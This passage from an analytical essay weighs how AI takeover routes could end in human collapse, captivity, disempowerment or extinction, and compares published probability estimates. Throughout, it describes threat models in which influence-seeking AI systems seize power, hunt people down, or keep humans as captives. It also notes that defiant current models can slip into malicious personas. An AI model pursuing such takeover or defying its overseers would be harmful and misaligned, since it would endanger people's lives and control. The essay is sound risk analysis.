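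Like rats, humans live in almost every climate and eat almost anything, so they are hard to kill off by accident. But like apes, they breed slowly, so they would take a long time to recover from repeated losses. They can also understand a threat and plan against it, which helps them survive but gives an opponent a reason to kill them.

A maximizer or a machine economy that took over the farmland would threaten humans as habitat loss threatens animals, and industrial overheating would add a threat similar to pollution. Influence-seeking systems might instead hunt people down, but mostly while people could still fight back. The smallpox campaign eradicated the disease because health workers continued until there were no cases left, whereas a war against humans that ended once they were harmless would probably leave some alive. The main danger to the survivors would then be losing their habitat.

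A few species have survived only because people chose to keep them. The last wild European bison died in the 1920s, and all those alive today descend from a dozen captive animals. A small captive population would likewise be enough for humans to survive, but only if their captors wanted to keep them alive.

### Whether deaths would be few or nearly total

John Clark Levin, responding to Ryan Greenblatt's notes on AI takeover, argues that AI would probably kill either relatively few people or nearly everyone. One reason is that people who saw that industry was about to boil the oceans would resist desperately, and either defeat the AI before it became too strong or give it a reason to exterminate them. For billions to die as bystanders while the rest survived, the AI would need a very particular attitude, caring enough about people to spare those who resisted but too little to avoid killing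 billions as a side effect.

Levin also argues that defences tend to hold until they suddenly fail. During a pandemic, hospitals keep most patients alive, but deaths can rise more than tenfold once the hospitals are full and drug factories close. An army may protect a population from genocide until the army loses. Levin compares the range of outcomes to airliner accidents. Most accidents kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill around half of the passengers, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles would do that.

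Greenblatt's approach leaves much more room for outcomes in which only some people die. An AI with a slight reason to spare people might shelter some and let others die, depending on how much each rescue would delay it. Levin doubts that a hostile AI would calculate so carefully. Levin argues that when current models defy humans, they have usually slipped into a delusional or malicious persona, and that a more powerful system in that state might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests.

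The comparison with airliners is weak because passengers share one cabin and one impact. History offers closer parallels, many with intermediate death tolls. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that diseases brought by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas, and the Māori population fell by more than half. Those deaths were spread over generations, and most victims had no way to fight the cause.

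Levin's argument therefore works best for a sudden takeover, in which a single struggle decides the outcome. In a gradual failure, tenants in one country might starve while landowners elsewhere lived well, and people might never agree on when to resist. It seems very likely that some people would die along the way while others survived. The deaths would stop short of extinction only if the cause stopped or something protected the survivors, so a death count taken partway through would be a poor basis for predicting the outcome.

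Levin's "nearly everyone" also covers both extinction and a future in which a tiny fraction of humanity lives in zoo-like conditions. The death tolls are almost the same, but in the second case the human population could recover to billions if the keepers allowed it.

### Extinction through falling births

Humanity could also die out without anyone being killed. If women have one child each on average, each generation is about half the size of the one before. At that rate, 8 billion people would become about 950 after 23 generations, or about 700 years if a generation is 30 years. If nobody had children, the last human would die within about 120 years.

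One child per woman is not an absurd assumption, since South Korea's rate fell below that in 2018. But the calculation assumes that every group behaves the same way for centuries. Suppose that 100,000 people belong to a community whose women each have four children who grow up and stay in it. The community then doubles every generation while everyone else halves:

| Years from now | Everyone else | The community | Total |
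|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 billion | 100,000 | 8 billion |
| 240 | 31 million | 26 million | 57 million |
| 480 | 122,000 | 6.6 billion | 6.6 billion |

The total population never falls below about 57 million. The community would keep growing as long as fewer than half of each generation left. Several religious communities already have families this large. A free population is therefore unlikely to die out just because most of its members prefer small families.

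It could die out if something prevented the exceptions. Pollution might make people infertile whatever their beliefs, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count such a lasting change among the possible causes of extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that researchers have linked some widely used chemicals to declining fertility, but thinks it is too early to call them an extinction threat. Disempowerment could also threaten the community in the table. It needs ever more land, which it might be unable to buy in a machine economy, and AI systems that controlled its food or medicine could decide how many children it had.

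The effect of AI on births is largely unknown. Birth rates in rich countries were falling long before chatbots existed, and the research ÓhÉigeartaigh cites suggests that the world's population will peak and begin to shrink this century even without AI's influence. AI companions could replace partners for some people. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, many people come to regard robots as friends, partly because robots listen patiently, though the paper deliberately leaves out extinction through falling births. But robots that did housework and helped with childcare could make large families easier. Even if AI lowered births sharply, this would take centuries to bring humanity near extinction, far longer than the other routes.

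### If uploaded or altered people still count

Sienicki and Sienicki define extinction biologically, as the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*. They acknowledge that anyone who thinks successors could carry on humanity's future would have to define continuity and classify the outcomes differently.

If everyone agreed to live on as an upload after their body died, humanity would be extinct by the biological definition, but nobody would have died by a definition based on minds. If 10,000 people refused, the species would survive by either definition, although the number of biological humans would have fallen by more than 99.999%. Gradual changes to the body are harder to classify, because if each generation altered its children's genes a little, there might eventually be no *Homo sapiens* left even though no generation had been the last.

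If uploads count as human, survival does not require a minimum breeding population, since one stored copy of each person could be enough to bring everyone back. But uploads could not retreat to a place like the Amazon and live off the land if the power failed. Whoever owns the computers would also decide whether they run, so a disempowered population of uploads would always be close to captivity.

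### What tips each route into extinction

Any of the routes could stop at collapse, captivity or lasting loss of control. For each route, the table gives a plausible way this could happen and the condition under which the route would kill everyone instead.

| Route | Collapse | Captivity | Lasting loss of control | What tips it into extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizers | The systems fail before they have taken most of the land | Their goal rewards living humans, and real ones are easier to provide than fakes | Their goals need only limited resources | They can always use more resources, and sparing people does nothing for their goals |
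| Influence-seeking systems | The struggle destroys the industry that the machines depend on | They keep some people to trade, study or use | They gain power and have no use for the places where people live | They hunt down every group, or go on to take the resources that the last survivors need |
| An economy that stops supplying humans | Supply chains fail, but farmland remains and survivors can reach it | A wealthy owner or an AI system pays for a refuge | People keep enough land or income to feed themselves | Even the richest humans lose their property, and machines take the land of people who live outside the economy |
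| Industrial growth | Growth stops before the whole planet is too hot | Some system maintains cooled shelters | A limit on heat holds, or industry moves into space | Heat or the loss of farmland makes every region unliveable, and no shelter lasts |
| Falling births | Too few people remain to run a modern society | AI systems decide how many children people have | The population shrinks until groups with large families replace the rest | The cause affects every group, including those that want many children |

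## Estimates of how likely each outcome is

Many people have estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe, but the outcomes they consider range from a permanent loss of control to the death of every human. Some also estimate how likely extinction would be if AI had already taken over, which makes it look far more likely than in a forecast that includes the chance of things going well.

### The figures side by side

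*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked directly about the two parts of *What failure looks like*. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett sent it to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely each of several scenarios was to be the cause. Schuett dates the survey to August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared.

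The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, held an Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. It brought together superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) and experts on particular dangers. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about catastrophes that would kill more than a tenth of humanity.

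In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 1,321 answered. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the same question. In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who work on such dangers, answered a similar question.

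The remaining figures come from individuals. The most recent is from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and is quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

| Who and when | Assuming | Time limit | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, August 2020 | AI causes an existential catastrophe | None | Part I; Part II; sudden superintelligence; war and misuse; other | Means of 18%; 16%; 16%; 26%; 25% |
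| Clarke and Martin, 2021 | Part I happens | None | AI systems leave some humans alone | "Maybe 50:50" |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Nothing | 2100 | AI causes extinction | Medians of 3% (AI experts) and 0.38% (superforecasters) |
| Christiano, 2023 | Nothing | None | Takeover | 22% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Nothing | 10 years after powerful AI | Most humans die | 11% because of takeover, 9% for other reasons |
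| AI researchers, 2023 | Nothing | None | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Barten, 2024 | Christiano's scenario | None | Extinction, permanent dystopia or unrecoverable collapse | Under 0.1% |
| A reader replying to Barten | Christiano's scenario | None | Extinction | About 90% |
| Critch, 2024 | Nothing | 2050 | Extinction through loss of control; through industrial dehumanization | 35%; a further 50% |
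| Greenblatt for Redwood Research, 2025 | Takeover | 300 years for extinction | Extinction; average share of people who die | About 25%; about 50% |
| Levin, replying to Greenblatt | Nothing | None | Extinction or a tiny captive remnant; AI kills 1% to 99% of people; AI kills under 1% | 29%; 8%; 63% |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Nothing | 2100 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Median 25%, mean 34% |
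| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | Slow or rapid AI progress by 2030 | 2100 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | Expert medians of 2% (slow) and 10% (rapid) |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Nothing | 10 years | AI kills all humans | Over 10% |
| Language models tested by Kauk, November 2026 | Nothing | None | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median 10% |

### Christiano's two parts in the 2020 survey

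In the 2020 survey, Parts I and II together have 34% and sudden superintelligence has 16%, which seems to make gradual failure about twice as likely as sudden failure. The survey is much less informative about extinction, because respondents could also count any future in which humanity survives but falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. Part II required people to go extinct or lose all influence over the future. Part I only required them to lose some influence permanently, so a respondent could have given it a high probability while expecting nobody to die.

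Clarke and Martin's even odds allow a rough estimate. If half of all Part I catastrophes killed everyone, extinction through Part I would make up about 9% of existential catastrophes from AI. But Clarke and Martin gave those odds for a version of Part I in which the systems' measures of success are hard to fake. Survey respondents were also told to leave out of Part I any case that also involved Part II or a sudden takeover, so anyone who agreed with Christiano that Part I would probably end in a robot takeover should have put most of that probability under Part II.

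Respondents disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less, yet every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. The medians for the five named scenarios all fell between 10% and 12.5%, too close together to rank the scenarios. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, rating it at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Carlier and colleagues advise readers to treat the results only as indications of what researchers find plausible.

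### How deadly a takeover would be

Christiano gives a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance that most people die because of one, but the ratio of one half is only a rough guide to how often takeovers kill most people, because the two figures cover different periods. The 11% covers only deaths within ten years of AI that can make human labour obsolete, while the 22% has no deadline and includes 7% for takeovers by later systems that AI itself builds. If none of the deaths came from those later takeovers, most people would die in 11 out of 15 of the earlier ones, or 73%.

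Christiano put the chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of powerful AI at 46%, compared with 20% for the death of most people. The difference comes from takeovers that leave most people alive and from other lasting failures, such as a permanent dystopia. He did not give a separate figure for extinction.

Greenblatt's 25% for extinction after a takeover is the sum of three guesses, rounded up:

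- 15% for industrial expansion
- about 5% for killing during the takeover or to keep power afterwards
- 4% for AI systems that actively want to kill people or do something equivalent to them

To estimate the danger from industry, Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the systems have at least a slight motive to keep people alive and a 20% chance that such a motive isn't enough to save them. A slight motive therefore saves people in about 70% of takeovers. After allowing for stronger motives and for systems that don't want to expand quickly, Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance that industry kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. Counting all causes, a quarter of takeovers end in extinction. In the rest, about 35% of people die on average, so the average share of people killed across all takeovers is about half.

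One reader of the notes found this reasoning sensible but gave AI systems only a 10% to 15% chance of having even a slight motive. Replacing the guess of 85% in Greenblatt's calculation with 12.5% would mean that a slight motive saved people in 10% of takeovers instead of about 70%, so people would probably die rather than survive.

Levin's three figures cover all futures, including those without a takeover, and add up to 100%. Levin also estimates that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. This matches the three figures if "takeover" means the 37% of futures in which AI kills more than 1% of people, and if about half of humanity dies in the middle group, which makes up 8% of futures: (29 + 4) / 37 is 89%. On that reading, 78% of takeovers (29 / 37) would end in extinction or a tiny captive remnant, about three times Greenblatt's figure for extinction.

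Part of the gap comes from definitions. The calculation leaves out any takeover that kills almost nobody. Greenblatt would also count the captives as survivors, but would count people as dead if AI systems had changed them into radically different people without their consent.

The overall chance of extinction also depends on the chance of takeover. In a 2026 comment, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research put the chance of takeover within ten years at about 35% and mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow. Combining that figure with Greenblatt's estimate for extinction after a takeover gives about a 9% chance of extinction. Using Christiano's 22% chance of takeover instead would give between 5% and 6%, but Christiano and Greenblatt mean different things by takeover.

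### Applying the figures to a gradual failure

Christiano counts any world governed by AI systems that neither share human values nor care much about helping people, however they came to power. Greenblatt uses a narrower definition, which requires the systems to seize effectively all power. It excludes cases in which they acquire that power through payment or trade with humans and largely keep their side of the deals.

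Greenblatt's 25% therefore does not carry over directly to a gradual failure. It would apply to Part II if influence-seeking systems used a cascade of failures to seize control. If companies and governments instead paid AI systems to take over one function after another, and the systems did what they had promised, the estimate would not apply, even if people ended up just as powerless. Extinction might be less likely in that case, since no one would have to be killed in a struggle for power. But it might be more likely, because competition and impatience could override a slight concern for humans that would otherwise save them.

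Critch's 50% chance of extinction through industrial dehumanization comes closest to an estimate for this case. It is separate from the 35% chance Critch gives to extinction after people lose control of one of the first AGI systems. Together, the figures imply that if humanity gets past that earlier danger, it still has about a 77% chance (50 out of the remaining 65) of dying out through industrial dehumanization. Critch expected the last human deaths in this process between 2040 and 2050, but meant the figures as a forecast that people could still change.

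Critch splits the estimates by cause, not by how people die. If AI escaped human control and then starved everyone by taking over industry, the 35% would include those deaths. The total chance of extinction through an economy that stops supplying humans is therefore the 50% plus an unknown part of the 35%.

The reader who answered with 90% gave an estimate at least 900 times Barten's, but the two had different systems in mind. Barten was considering systems too weak to take over the world alone, while the reader imagined powerful optimisers that change the world a great deal and do not care about people. Someone who thought the two pictures equally likely, and accepted each estimate for its own picture, would arrive at about 45%. The 0.1% estimate also came before the replies that lowered Barten's confidence.

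### Questions that combine extinction with disempowerment

The best-known survey figure, the 5% from AI researchers in 2023, covers other outcomes as well as extinction. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, respondents answered four versions of the question, all about something like extinction, and the median was 5% for three and 10% for the other. The wording does not seem to affect the result much, but these medians do not show how much of the 5% is the chance that everyone dies.

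In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, respondents gave a median 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment when asked specifically about humans failing to control AI, but 5% when asked about AI in general. A failure of control cannot be more likely to cause the disaster than AI in general, because it is one of the ways AI could cause it. The contradiction may have arisen because different people answered the two questions, but it suggests that a gap between 5% and 10% means little.

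Who answers makes a much larger difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard a slightly altered version of the question. Before the event, their mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than average, and AI had advanced in the two years between the surveys. Summit attendees gave a median of 25%. Most of them had chosen to work on these dangers, and one critic objected that the organisers had invited people who already shared a particular outlook.

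Asking about extinction and disempowerment in a single question hides how likely people think each one is and what they count as disempowerment. One attendee at the summit put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment considerably more likely. Another did not count a loss of human control as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future, so two people who expect the same future could give very different answers.

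The language models' estimates vary far less than people's. Kauk found that the middle 90% of the models' estimates ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. The 241 opinions are not independent, because the models probably learned from the same published estimates, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Loss of control was the cause given in 88% of answers and competitive pressure in 10%, though a gradual failure could fit either category.

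Fewer estimates separate extinction from other bad outcomes. Hubinger's figure of over 10% within a decade is explicitly for AI killing all humans, but Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher quoted by Axios, spoke of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes". In an online discussion after August 2025, one commenter put extinction at 15% to 30% and expected permanent disempowerment in about nine tenths of the remaining futures. That implies a chance of about 63% to 77% for disempowerment without extinction.

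Two researchers who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment* have expressed views that sound similar but concern different outcomes. In August 2025, David Duvenaud gave a 70% to 80% chance of "doom" by 2100, by which he meant the destruction of much of what humanity values, not necessarily human extinction. Krueger (2026) wrote that complete disempowerment followed by extinction, whether quick or gradual, could be more likely than not.

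### Forecasts of mass death

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey separates death from disempowerment, but its threshold for deaths is far below extinction. A catastrophe that killed 15% of humanity would count, even though nearly seven billion people would survive. The median expert forecast gives such a catastrophe a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress by 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. In the rapid-progress scenario, experts attributed about two thirds of all the risk of such a catastrophe to AI.

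The survey could also miss a slow disaster, because the deaths have to fall within five years. If AI caused the deaths of 2% of the people alive each year, the toll would be 9.6% over five years, just below the threshold, but 45% over 30 years. Gradually spreading hunger in an automated economy might therefore kill billions without counting as a catastrophe.

In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a June 2026 study, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A million deaths or $100 billion in losses could be enough to count as a catastrophe, so these figures cannot be compared with estimates of extinction.

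In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a median chance of 3% for human extinction from AI by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate when they assumed that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070, so part of the disagreement was about how soon such AI would exist. Even without the seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of individual answers ranged from less than one in a million to 37%.

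*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants in 2023 to find out why they disagreed. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100, and the median sceptic gave 1%. Their main question instead covered extinction or a collapse in which, for a million years, either the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed tiny. It would not have counted an outcome in which humans survived but held no power in a booming machine economy.

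### What the numbers rest on

These probabilities are personal judgments, not rates calculated from past cases. Christiano called his own figures best guesses, said they changed from day to day, and asked readers to treat them as having half a significant figure. Greenblatt described the Redwood Research notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who gives a figure of 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone offering such numbers was making a wild guess.

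Prominent people disagree almost completely about how likely an AI catastrophe is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Yann LeCun, who considers the probability effectively zero, with Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%. Axios gives Yampolskiy's figure as 99.99%, which would lower the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 1% to 0.01%.

Some researchers also object to asking for such numbers at all. Tim van Erven, who took part in an AI Impacts survey and later regretted it, complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey asked about extinction without specifying a mechanism. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, replies that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. Van Erven's objection matters especially for gradual failure, because respondents who have not considered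 how the last survivors would die may be giving a probability for an outcome much less severe than extinction.

RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that when surveys ask open questions instead, most AI researchers do not mention extinction and tend to name more immediate worries. This is consistent with a median of 5%, since a person can think extinction has a one in 20 chance and still name a problem that is already happening. It shows that a survey's format can affect how central extinction seems to researchers' concerns.

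Forecasting records have not settled the disagreement either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the 2022 participants on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well, so their records give no clear reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%. A correct forecast of extinction could never be scored, and skill at predicting events a few years away may not carry over to extinction.

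The figures show that many informed people take extinction seriously, but they are not reliable enough to distinguish a 5% chance from a 10% one or to rank the paths to extinction by likelihood. An estimate with its steps laid out is more useful than a survey median, even one drawn from more people, because readers can change the steps they disagree with. For example, a reader who rejects Greenblatt's 85% can substitute another figure and see how the result changes.
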